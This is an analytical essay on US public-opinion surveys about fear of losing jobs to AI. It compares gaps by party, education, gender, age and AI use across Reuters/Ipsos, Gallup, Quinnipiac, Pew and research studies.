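Fear varied far more by party, at 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. That 14-point gap is well outside the 3.7-point margin of error for the difference, calculated from the margins Ipsos gives for the two groups.

In reporting this 14-point party gap, Reuters noted that the Democratic Party "attracts more college graduates", while Republicans have drawn more working-class voters since Donald Trump's rise. That is true, but it cannot explain the gap if fear barely varies by education. The contribution of education alone is the difference in the parties' shares of graduates multiplied by the difference in fear between graduates and non-graduates. If 45% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans were graduates, and graduates were 3 points more afraid, education would account for 0.15 × 3, or less than half a point of the 14. Even if every Democrat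 were a graduate and no Republican were, it would account for only 3 points. With the more realistic shares of 45% and 30%, graduates would have to be 93 points more afraid than non-graduates to produce the full gap.

The parties' use of AI doesn't explain the gap either. Regular use barely differed (38% of Democrats, 41% of Republicans), and Gottfried and colleagues found nearly equal chatbot use, at 50% and 49%. This is a little surprising, because graduates use AI more and a larger share of Democrats are graduates. Given the shares of graduates above, the 16-point education gap in use would put Democrats about 2 points ahead.

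*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in a Gallup panel of workers used AI frequently in their jobs in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same level of education. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more. So the party difference in AI use at work comes mostly from the kinds of jobs that Democrats and Republicans have.

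Bloom and Makridis report that Democrats tend to work in occupations more exposed to AI, which might give them more reason to worry. But if they were more exposed only because more of them are graduates, that would not explain the difference in fear, since graduates are not noticeably more afraid. Democrats would have to be more exposed than Republicans with similar education. That is possible, but it seems unlikely to account for all 14 points of the difference.

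Party differences could also be hiding an effect of education. If graduates were 5 points more afraid than non-graduates among Democrats, but 5 points less afraid among Republicans, the differences would largely cancel out in the national figures. Reuters would correctly report that fear was fairly even by education, although education mattered in both parties. Checking this would require a table that splits the answers by party and education together.

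### Why the parties may have moved apart

Democrats may be gloomier about AI in general, and their answers to the household question may reflect that mood. In the same poll, 84% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans were concerned about AI eliminating jobs in some professions, and 80% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans were concerned about its increased use. Those gaps of 12 and 9 points are not much smaller than the 14-point gap on household jobs. If Democrats were afraid mainly because of the jobs they hold, the gap should be much wider on the household question than on the others.

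The fear may not be only about AI. When Ipsos asked how the war in Iran would affect gas prices over the next year, 83% of Democrats expected prices to get worse, compared with 34% of Republicans, even though drivers in both parties buy the same gas. Only 4% of Democrats approved of how Trump was handling the economy, compared with 66% of Republicans. The 14-point gap in job fears is modest by comparison, and this general pessimism probably affected some answers to the question about losing work.

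Earlier surveys support the idea that politics matters, because Republicans used to be the more worried party. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) report how many people told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. From 2021, early in Joe Biden's presidency, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say this. By June 2025, a few months after Trump returned to office, the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The share of graduates in each party could hardly have changed enough to cause this shift.

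But the change of president doesn't explain everything. The share of Democrats who were mostly concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while their own party held the White House, perhaps because ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022. It rose only to 51% over the next two years. Among Republicans, the share fell by 9 points after 2023. The change of president may therefore explain the fall among Republicans better than the rise among Democrats.

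Trust in the government has changed more sharply. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of each party with little or no confidence in those who regulate and develop AI:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
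| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys the presidency changed hands, and distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats while falling by 9 among Republicans. Views of companies moved in the same directions but by less. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, so its groups are broader than those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.)

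Distrust of the government could plausibly add to job fears. Someone who expects the government to restrain employers, or at least to help people who are laid off, has less reason to fear AI than someone who doesn't. But Pew asked about regulation and responsible development, not jobs, and the table does not show that the people who lost trust are the ones who fear for their work. Democrats may have come to distrust the Trump administration on nearly everything, including AI.

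Partisans may also be reacting to which side the technology companies seem to be on. In an annual ranking of well-known companies by the polling firm Harris, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift limits on the military and surveillance uses of its models, had a gap of only 1 point. These gaps fit the idea that people judge AI companies partly by their relations with Trump, though two companies are weak evidence. The Harris Poll attributes some of the Republicans' trust to the administration's embrace of AI, and the Democrats' doubts largely to worries about lost jobs and concentrated power.

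Axios also reported that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. The question did not mention households or being put out of work, so this 8-point gap is not directly comparable with the 14-point gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but Democrats were more worried in both. Axios suggested that part of the shift reflects young people, who lean Democratic and worry about entry-level jobs. But age, like education, cannot explain much of the party gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll if fear is about even across age groups.

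The parties have also diverged on dangers that have little to do with work. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious in September 2026, compared with 29% of Republicans. Occupation does not easily explain the rise among liberals, so a general political shift is more likely.

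Politicians may encourage the divide by how they talk about AI and jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, found that roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI's effects on work described AI as a threat. Parties of the right mostly spoke of opportunity and productivity, while social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Voters who listen to their own party's politicians would therefore hear different forecasts for the same job. The study did not measure whether anyone believed them.

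Many Republicans shared the fear about jobs, with nearly half fearing for a job in their own household and more than seven in ten concerned about jobs in some professions. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers. Few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

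## Do other surveys find the same even spread?

Like the Reuters/Ipsos poll, other surveys mostly find that graduates and non-graduates are about equally afraid of losing work to AI, though the two groups were far apart as recently as 2021. Education makes little difference to whether people expect AI to destroy jobs in general or worry that it will end their own, but a large difference to whether they expect AI to improve their job and whether they think this is a good time to look for another one.

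### Graduates caught up between 2021 and 2023

The longest record comes from the polling company Gallup, which has telephoned a random sample of adults most Augusts since 2017. It reads workers a list of possible setbacks and asks whether they worry about each one "happening to you, personally, in the near future". One setback on the list is that their job will become obsolete because of technology. The question doesn't mention AI, so a warehouse worker might be thinking of robots. But unlike the Reuters/Ipsos question, it is only about the respondent's own job.

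According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, the share of workers with this fear stayed between 13% and 17% from 2017 to 2021, then reached 22% in 2023. Among graduates, it rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while among non-graduates it was "virtually unchanged at 24%". ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and Gallup suggested that programs able to write text and computer code were changing people's idea of what technology could replace.

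Gallup attributed the national increase "almost entirely" to graduates, which slightly overstates their contribution. Graduates made up about 40% of the weighted 2023 sample of workers, so a 12-point rise among them would add about 5 points to the national figure, which rose by 7. Worry among non-graduates probably rose from about 20% to 24%, which would account for the other 2 points. Even so, non-graduates were two to three times as likely as graduates to be worried in 2021, and the two groups were nearly level by 2023.

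These are small samples. Only 491 workers answered the question in 2023, 239 of them graduates (Gallup 2023, topline and crosstabs), so the margin of error on the difference between graduates and non-graduates is about 8 points. The rise among graduates is too large to be due to chance, but the 4-point gap that remained in 2023 could be.

The crosstabs also show that 32% of people with a high school education or less were worried, compared with 16% of those with some college but no bachelor's degree. The 32% figure is based on just 78 people, so the true share could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Still, worry may vary a good deal among non-graduates even if it is spread evenly between graduates and non-graduates.

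Answers to Gallup's other questions show that graduates felt safer than non-graduates about ordinary job risks, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the threat was technology. In 2023, 14% of graduates worried about a layoff, compared with 23% of non-graduates (combining Gallup's two groups), and 10% worried about a cut in working hours, compared with 25%. Graduates were even somewhat more likely to worry about their job becoming obsolete than about a layoff. That is odd, since an obsolete job usually ends in a layoff, but some graduates may have had a slower or vaguer threat in mind.

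Worry has since risen again. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers were worried in August 2026, up 7 points in a year. The sample was again small, at 507 workers (Gallup, 2026). A Malaysian news story about the poll, Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), reports that 29% of graduates and 25% of non-graduates were worried.

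The story may have reversed those two numbers, as it may have done with its 2017 figures, which it gives as 15% for graduates and 10% for non-graduates. With graduates at 40% of workers, those 2017 figures would make the national figure 12%, but Gallup's was 13%. Swapping them gives exactly 13% and fits better with the 8% of graduates who were worried in 2021. The national total for 2026 can't show which order is right, because both round to 27%. But the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so a 4-point gap in either direction is compatible with no gap.

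### What people expect for the country

Most Americans think AI will leave the country with fewer jobs. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Only 5% expected more, and 14% were not sure. Among those who gave a view, 83% expected fewer. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on a September 2026 poll, also describes Americans as concerned that AI may take jobs, though optimistic about what it will do for science.

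Quinnipiac University's telephone polls also found similar levels of pessimism about jobs among graduates and non-graduates. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 73% of graduates and 68% of non-graduates thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. That 5-point gap is within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 6 points. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the figures were 57% and 56%, so pessimism rose by more than 10 points in both groups within a year.

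In the 2026 poll, graduates were more likely than non-graduates to be very or somewhat concerned about AI in general (86% to 77%), but they were also more likely to be excited about it (43% to 31%). Nearly equal shares were very concerned, at 39% of graduates and 38% of non-graduates.

In June 2026, a few days after the Reuters poll, Ipsos used the same KnowledgePanel to survey 1,533 people aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one. The survey asked about working life more broadly and was commissioned by the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) shows that 67% expected AI to make the worker experience worse, while 30% expected AI to improve it. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) reports that this view was consistent across education, gender, race and income.

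The 67% is hard to interpret because that question's pessimistic answer combined two predictions, that AI would eliminate jobs and that it would put more pressure on workers to be productive. A nurse who expects no layoffs but a faster pace would probably have chosen it. Graduates and non-graduates could also have chosen it for different reasons, and the published figures would not show the difference.

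### What workers expect for their own jobs

In the Groundwork survey, workers were much less gloomy about their own jobs. Ipsos offered the 1,309 respondents who had a job five predictions and let them pick one:

| Effect of AI on the respondent's own job | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| AI will replace it | 6% |
| AI will improve it by helping with some tasks | 34% |
| AI will worsen it by making some tasks harder | 12% |
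| AI will worsen it by making it less fulfilling | 12% |
| AI won't affect it | 34% |
| Skipped the question | 2% |

The 6% is far lower than the 53% who feared for a job in their household the same month, but the two questions are very different. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of losing their job to AI has good reason to worry but not to predict that AI "will replace my job". The Groundwork survey also left out other people's jobs. The 6% is therefore closer to the share of workers who expect to lose their job to AI than to the share who worry about it.

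Answers to this question varied a lot by education. Nearly half of graduates expected AI to improve their job, compared with one in five workers with a high school education or less. Graduates also used AI more, and about half of them used it at work at least a few times a month. Many non-graduates who did not expect an improvement presumably thought AI wouldn't affect their job at all, though Ipsos did not publish the full breakdown.

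People can expect AI to help them do their job and also fear that it will end that job. A translator may find that software halves the time each document takes, but the agency could then need half as many translators. The Groundwork question allowed only one answer, so anybody who held both views had to leave one out. It is therefore poor evidence that graduates feel safer.

Quinnipiac's question is a better test, because it asks about worry directly. In March 2026 it asked 800 workers how concerned they were that AI might make their job obsolete, and 30% were very or somewhat concerned. It also asked whether they used AI to help them do their job. The pattern by education was the one in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in a sharper form:

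| Workers, March 2026 | Use AI for their job | Concerned that AI may make their job obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50% | 30% |
| Non-graduates | 22% | 30% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 11% | 30% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 27% | 32% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 41% | 31% |
| Over $200,000 | 62% | 21% |
| White-collar | 49% | 32% |
| Blue-collar | 18% | 22% |
| Men | 36% | 23% |
| Women | 28% | 39% |

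Graduates were more than twice as likely as non-graduates to use AI at work, but just as likely to be concerned about their job. This is the closest thing to independent confirmation of the Reuters finding. A different organization reached people in a different way and asked only workers about only their own jobs, so neither retired people's answers nor worries about a partner's job could have produced the result.

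Income shows much the same pattern. Use of AI at work rose from 11% in the poorest households to 41% in those with $100,000 to $200,000, while concern stayed at about three in ten in every group except the richest, where it was lower. Gallup's 2023 figures were less even, with 36% of workers in households under $50,000 worried about technology, compared with 17% of those at $100,000 or more. These comparisons between groups don't show whether the individuals who use AI are the ones who worry.

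Graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to be concerned overall (30%), but they matched less closely on strong concern. Among non-graduates, 12% were very concerned and 18% somewhat concerned, compared with 7% and 23% of graduates. The 5-point gap in the strongest answer is about as large as its margin of error. Non-graduates were also more likely to be "not concerned at all" (53% to 41%), so their opinions were more spread out. If the Reuters/Ipsos answers follow the same pattern, non-graduates are overrepresented both among the most worried people and among those who aren't worried at all.

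There could also be a modest difference in the totals that the poll missed by chance. The margin of error on the gap between graduates and non-graduates in this question is about 8 points. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, which included 867 workers, 25% of graduates and 19% of non-graduates were concerned. That 6-point gap is also within the margin of error, if weighting affected the two polls to a similar degree. Over the following year, non-graduates were catching up with graduates, as concern rose by 11 points among non-graduates and 5 among graduates. Gallup had found the opposite between 2021 and 2023, with graduates catching up with non-graduates.

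Across three other polls, graduates were on average about 3 points more worried about their own jobs than non-graduates, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The gap was 6 points in Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, zero in its 2026 poll and 4 points in Gallup's August 2026 poll. If the Malaysian story swapped Gallup's figures for the two groups, the average falls to less than 1 point. Graduates may be slightly more worried than non-graduates, but the difference is very unlikely to be anywhere near the 28-point gap in AI use at work.

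Quinnipiac also found that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to expect fewer job opportunities (78% to 61%), but among workers, 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were concerned about their own job. This is weak evidence that Democrats' greater household job fear comes partly from a gloomier view of the country. The party groups are small, and a year earlier 31% of working Democrats were concerned, compared with 16% of Republicans.

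### Women, men and the young

Quinnipiac found that 39% of working women and 23% of working men were concerned about their own jobs. The margin of error on that 16-point gap is about 8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Women were also more concerned in 2025, by 11 points. Men use AI more at work, which is another sign that groups with more users aren't necessarily more afraid.

The household wording of the Reuters/Ipsos question could hide even a gap this large. With Quinnipiac's figures, and assuming again that partners' fears are independent, the chance that at least one person in a two-earner couple is concerned is

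1 − 0.77 × 0.61 = 0.53,

whichever partner answers. Once people who live alone are included, the gender gap might shrink from 16 points to about 4. The calculation also helps to explain why household fear is so much more common than fear for one's own job. (The match with the 53% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is a coincidence.)

Gallup's results were somewhat different. In 2023, 22% of the men and 23% of the women it surveyed worried that technology would make their job obsolete, and worry had risen equally in both groups since 2021. But the sample included only 173 women, so the true gap could have been several points. Quinnipiac asked specifically about AI, and women may be more wary of AI than of technology in general. In its 2026 poll, 61% of women thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 49% of men.

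Gallup found a clear divide by age. Astro Awani reported that in August 2026, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 were worried about their job becoming obsolete, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over. Worry in the younger group had risen by 8 points in a year and by 24 since 2017. The divide was already there in 2023, when 28% of workers under 35 were worried, compared with 14% of those aged 55 and over. An older worker who plans to retire in five years has less time left in which technology could make their job obsolete.

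The workers Quinnipiac polled in March 2026 don't fit that explanation. Concern about their own jobs was highest among baby boomers (35%) and millennials (34%), and lower among Generation Z (26%) and Generation X (25%). The sample had too few workers in each generation for this order to be reliable, and some of those boomers may do office work that AI already handles well. Still, these results make the evidence on age less consistent than the evidence on education.

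Young people's expectations for the country have changed faster than those of their elders. McClain and Park give these shares of adults who think that AI will lead to fewer jobs:

| Age | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Adults under 30 had been less pessimistic than middle-aged people, but by 2026 they had caught up. The Bentley-Gallup survey found a similar rise among young adults, from 62% to 75% in a single year, but the share expecting fewer jobs also rose among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84%. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities, yet only about a quarter of Generation Z workers were concerned about their current job. Many of them may worry less about losing a job than about never getting the one they trained for.

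### Keeping a job and finding another

Graduates are much less likely than non-graduates to think this is a good time to look for work. In a January 2026 Gallup survey of adults, 27% of graduates and 44% of non-graduates said it was a good time to find a quality job. Axios' *College-educated workers think the job market is as bad as it was* (2026) reports that this was the widest gap since Gallup's record began in 2001. Until 2024, people with more education had been more optimistic. A separate Gallup survey of workers found nearly the same gap, at 19% of graduates and 35% of non-graduates.

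So graduates were much gloomier than non-graduates about finding a job, but in the same months they were no more worried about losing one to AI. The two views are compatible because companies had been hiring few people but also dismissing few. In such a market, someone can feel fairly secure in their job and still dread having to find another. Axios reported that unemployment was only 4.4% in February, while hiring, apart from a brief drop in the pandemic, was at its weakest since 2013. The slump was worst in white-collar work. In March, advertised jobs were 29% below their pre-pandemic level for software developers and 27% below for marketing, while manufacturing had more openings than before the pandemic. Fortune (2026) likewise attributes graduates' pessimism to two years of weak hiring in fields such as software and advertising.

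AI may be part of the reason for the gloom, but the Gallup question doesn't mention it. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, told Axios that educated acquaintances were mostly "pretty freaked" about what AI would mean for their jobs. She added that graduates lean Democratic and may be reacting to politics. Party probably explains some of the 17-point gap that Gallup found, but not most of it. If the share of Democrats were 15 points higher among graduates than among non-graduates, the share of Republicans were 15 points lower, and Republicans were 40 points more optimistic than Democrats about finding work, party would account for 0.15 × 40, or 6 points.

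Young Americans were also more pessimistic about finding work than older Americans, and the gap was wider than in any other country Gallup surveyed, according to Axios' *America's job market optimism gap is the worst in the world* (2026). In most of the 141 places surveyed, young people were about as hopeful as their elders or more so.

### The surveys side by side

In the last column of this table, a plus sign means graduates were more likely than non-graduates to give the answer, and a minus sign means they were less likely.

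| Survey | Answer given | Who answered | Graduates | Non-graduates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | Concerned that AI will put someone in the household out of work | 4,531 adults | Not published | Not published | "Fairly evenly" spread |
| Gallup, August 2021 | Worried that technology will make own job obsolete | Workers | 8% | About 20–24% | −12 to −16 |
| Gallup, August 2023 | Same | 491 workers | 20% | 24% | −4 |
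| Gallup, August 2026 | Same | 507 workers | 29% | 25% | +4 (order uncertain) |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete | 867 workers | 25% | 19% | +6 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Same | 800 workers | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | AI will reduce job opportunities | 1,562 adults | 57% | 56% | +1 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Same | 1,397 adults | 73% | 68% | +5 |
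| Ipsos for Groundwork, June 2026 | AI will make the worker experience worse | 1,533 people in the labor force | About 67% | About 67% | Small |
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June 2026 | AI will improve own job | 1,309 workers | Nearly half | One in five (high school or less) | More than +20 |
| Gallup, January 2026, in Axios | Good time to find a quality job | US adults | 27% | 44% | −17 |

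## Are people who use AI more afraid, or less?

Graduates use AI more than non-graduates and are about as afraid of losing work to it, but this doesn't show whether the individuals who use AI are the ones who are afraid. Some coverage of the Reuters/Ipsos poll assumed that they are. Da Costa wrote in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, on the technology site Gadget Review, that educated users "are the most worried about AI stealing their jobs" and that people fear AI more the better they understand it.

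The published results support neither statement. Reuters reported that fear was fairly even across education levels and gave no figure for fear among people who use AI. The mistake may have come from the party figures. Reuters mentioned that Democrats attract more graduates just before reporting that Democrats were more worried, and da Costa seems to have concluded that graduates must be more worried too. The article's example of an anxious knowledge worker is Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey who told Reuters about losing a job writing advocacy letters and suspecting that AI had a role. Reuters didn't report whether Schalhoub has a degree or uses AI.

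### What the poll's totals leave open

Ipsos asked the same people about AI use and job fears, so a crosstab of the two questions would show whether those who use AI are more or less afraid. Neither Reuters nor Ipsos appears to have published one, and the totals alone are consistent with almost any relationship between use and fear.

Picture 100 graduates, of whom 50 regularly use AI and 53 fear for a job in their household. (Reuters gave no percentage for graduates, so the 53 is the national figure.) If all 50 non-users are afraid, only 3 of the frightened people are users, and fear among users is 3 in 50, or 6%. If all 50 users are afraid, fear among users is 100% and only 3 non-users share it. The same reasoning for non-graduates, 34% of whom regularly use AI, gives an even wider range:

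| | Share who use AI and are afraid | Fear among users | Fear among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, smallest overlap | 3% | 6% | 100% |
| Graduates, largest overlap | 50% | 100% | 6% |
| Non-graduates, smallest overlap | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Non-graduates, largest overlap | 34% | 100% | 29% |

The extremes are absurd as descriptions of real people, but they fit the published totals exactly as well as anything in between.

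Comparing graduates with non-graduates might seem to narrow this down, since if AI users were more afraid, the group with more users should be more afraid too. It should, but only slightly. Suppose that 59% of users and 49% of non-users are afraid, whatever their education. Fear would then be

0.50 × 59 + 0.50 × 49 = 54.0% among graduates, and

0.34 × 59 + 0.66 × 49 = 52.4% among non-graduates.

The national figure would be 53%, as Ipsos found. A 10-point difference between users and non-users would produce a difference of only 1.6 points between graduates and non-graduates, because the share of people who use AI is only 16 points higher among graduates. The margin of error on that comparison is about 3 points, so the poll could easily miss a difference that small. The expected gap between graduates and non-graduates would reach the margin only if users were about 19 points more afraid than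 non-users.

Graduates and other people could also report similar levels of fear because two differences cancel out. If users were 20 points more afraid than non-users, graduates' greater use would raise their fear by 3.2 points. But if graduates were also 3 points less afraid for some other reason, such as having more savings, the gap would be only 0.2 points. Assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them is called the ecological fallacy. It would be a fallacy of this kind to conclude from the similar levels of fear that using AI makes no difference, as it was to conclude from the party figures that educated users are the most afraid.

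### Surveys that compare users with non-users

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two surveys, each of about 1,300 adults, and splits the answers by how often people had used AI in the past month: never (non-users), once to "a few times" (light users), or many times or almost every day (heavy users). Annenberg asked in the spring survey how worried people were about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, and in the summer survey about AI's effects on the country over the next ten years.

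| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February–March 2026** | | | |
| Worried about own job or hours | 26% | 27% | 31% |
| Not working | 43% | 29% | 26% |
| Worried, among those with a job (calculated) | 46% | 39% | 42% |
| **June–July 2026** | | | |
| AI will be bad for employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be very bad for employment and jobs | 41% | 32% | 26% |
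| AI will be bad for the US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |

Among people who work, non-users were the most worried, but that order is not reliable. The survey included only about 110 non-users with jobs, so the margin of error on their difference from light users is around 13 points. Heavy users look the most worried in the first row only because more of the non-users have no job to lose. Many non-users are presumably retired, since adults 65 and over were the age group most likely never to use AI.

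The summer answers are more informative. Heavy users were far less likely than non-users to think AI would be bad for the country, but just as likely to think it would be bad for jobs. People can evidently like AI and still expect it to hurt jobs, though those who like it seem to expect less harm. Non-users were 15 points more likely than heavy users to expect a very bad effect on jobs, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

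Much larger surveys of workers suggest the opposite, that AI users are more afraid. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 25,146 American workers, conducted in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers estimated the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. People who used it at work gave an average of 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't. A few very high answers can pull up an average like this. Many workers in both groups saw almost no danger, with 40% of users and 53% of non-users putting the risk below 5%.

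The true difference may be slightly larger than 7 points. Hartley and colleagues asked non-users in just one round, March 2026, but had also asked users in four earlier rounds. If the users' average of 25% includes those rounds, and fear was rising, the users' figure for March alone would be higher.

Among users, fear also rose with the amount of use. Each additional ten hours a week went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk, even among workers in the same broad occupational group and of the same age, gender, race and education. The relationship is fairly weak in practice. The median user spent only five hours a week with AI, and someone who spent ten would be expected to give an estimate less than 2 points higher.

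What people used AI for mattered more. Hartley and colleagues split users at the median level of fear. In the less fearful group, 48.5% used AI for writing, compared with 33.9% in the more fearful group, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. The researchers say this is because a manager who gets help with a memo experiences AI as an assistant, while a programmer watches it do the central part of the job. This is plausible, but programmers also read about layoffs at technology firms and might worry even if they had never used a chatbot.

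### Employers can cause both use and fear

Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026. Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports that 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. According to O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, that was up from 15% in 2025, and the 2026 survey had a margin of error of 0.9 points. Among the 41% of respondents whose employer had adopted AI, 23% thought this likely, so the share among everyone else must have been about 14% or 15%.

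Those figures compare workplaces rather than users. Some people use AI without their employer's help, and others ignore the tools they are given. People who see colleagues leave also have reason to worry about their own jobs, whether or not they use AI. Kemp found that 23% of employees in organizations with AI said their employer was letting people go, compared with 16% elsewhere. They were also more likely to report serious disruption at work (27% to 17%). But organizations with AI were also more likely to be hiring (34% to 28%).

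Occupation can also create a misleading link between AI use and fear. Hartley and colleagues sorted workers by their occupation's exposure to AI, regardless of whether they used it. Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk of losing their job at 21% on average, compared with 16% for the others. AI is also most useful in exposed jobs, so users would be more afraid than non-users even if using AI didn't affect fear. Comparing people within broad occupational groups only partly solves this problem, because one group can include both programmers and help-desk technicians.

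Surveys of employees also leave out people who have already lost their jobs. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell) reports that 62% of laid-off workers had used AI at most once a year, compared with 50% of those still employed. The surveys therefore miss some of the non-users with most to fear, which could make non-users look calmer than they are. The effect is probably small, because laid-off workers are few compared with the employed. Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their job.

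### Productivity may matter more than use

The economists Bracha, Hagler and Tang looked at how much AI helped people at work, and found that fear was highest in the middle. They report in the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that the share of workers worried about losing their job to AI roughly doubled in a year, from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025. They then compared workers who had come across AI but differed in whether they agreed that it made them more productive, adjusting for income, industry, age, education and other traits:

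| "Since the introduction of AI, I feel more productive at work" | Share of these workers | Worried about losing their job to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% |

Most of the workers who strongly disagreed had not given any tasks to AI, and they probably have jobs in which it is of little use. Those in the neutral group had given it some of their work but gained little from it. They were also the most likely to report new and unmanageable expectations, at 19%. An insurance clerk could end up in this group if the employer expects twice as many claims a day because of AI, but the clerk spends the time it saves fixing its mistakes.

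If this is right, comparing users with non-users is too crude, because users include both the most anxious workers and some of the calmest. But the survey covered only about 1,300 heads of household, and the calm enthusiasts were 6% of those with jobs and some contact with AI, which is fewer than 80 people. Confident people may also be quicker to say both that AI makes them productive and that their job is safe.

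### Following the same workers over time

Gallup has also surveyed the same panel members repeatedly, so each worker's answers can be compared over time. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, by Makridis, draws on four rounds of these surveys from 2023 to early 2026. Only 3% to 4% of all workers thought it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. In most rounds, the share was more than twice as high among workers who used AI at least a few times a week as among those who used it less often.

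*The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) includes a broader measure of fear that counts people who thought job loss somewhat likely. Frequent AI use was associated with an increase of 3 to 12.9 points on this measure, depending on which other factors the calculation included.

This link was weaker in supportive workplaces. Among workers who gave their employer the highest rating for treating them with respect, the extra fear that went with frequent use was 6.8 points smaller than among other workers. Among those who felt most strongly that their organization cared about their wellbeing, it was 11.1 points smaller. These differences held when Makridis tracked the same people over time, so they can't be due only to some people being more anxious than others. Among infrequent users, the quality of management made little difference to fear. Frequent users may therefore be reacting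 more to what they expect their employer to do with the software than to the software itself.

Makridis writes that AI use "raises anxiety about job displacement", which goes further than the evidence. Tracking the same workers over time rules out personality differences as the explanation, but not events that change use and fear together. If a company introduces a chatbot and freezes hiring in the same month, its employees will use AI more and worry more, but the hiring freeze may be causing the worry.

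### What happens when researchers assign people to use AI

An experiment can avoid this problem by deciding at random who uses AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) did this in *Rage Against the Machine*, a July 2023 study of 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three short work tasks: improving an email about a dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They then asked participants how likely it was that technology would replace them within five years, or that they would lose their job to someone with better technological skills.

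Using ChatGPT had no clear effect on the average answer to either question, but it did make people like AI more. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see it as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. This partly resembles the Annenberg survey, where heavy users were more positive about AI in general but about as likely as non-users to expect it to be bad for jobs.

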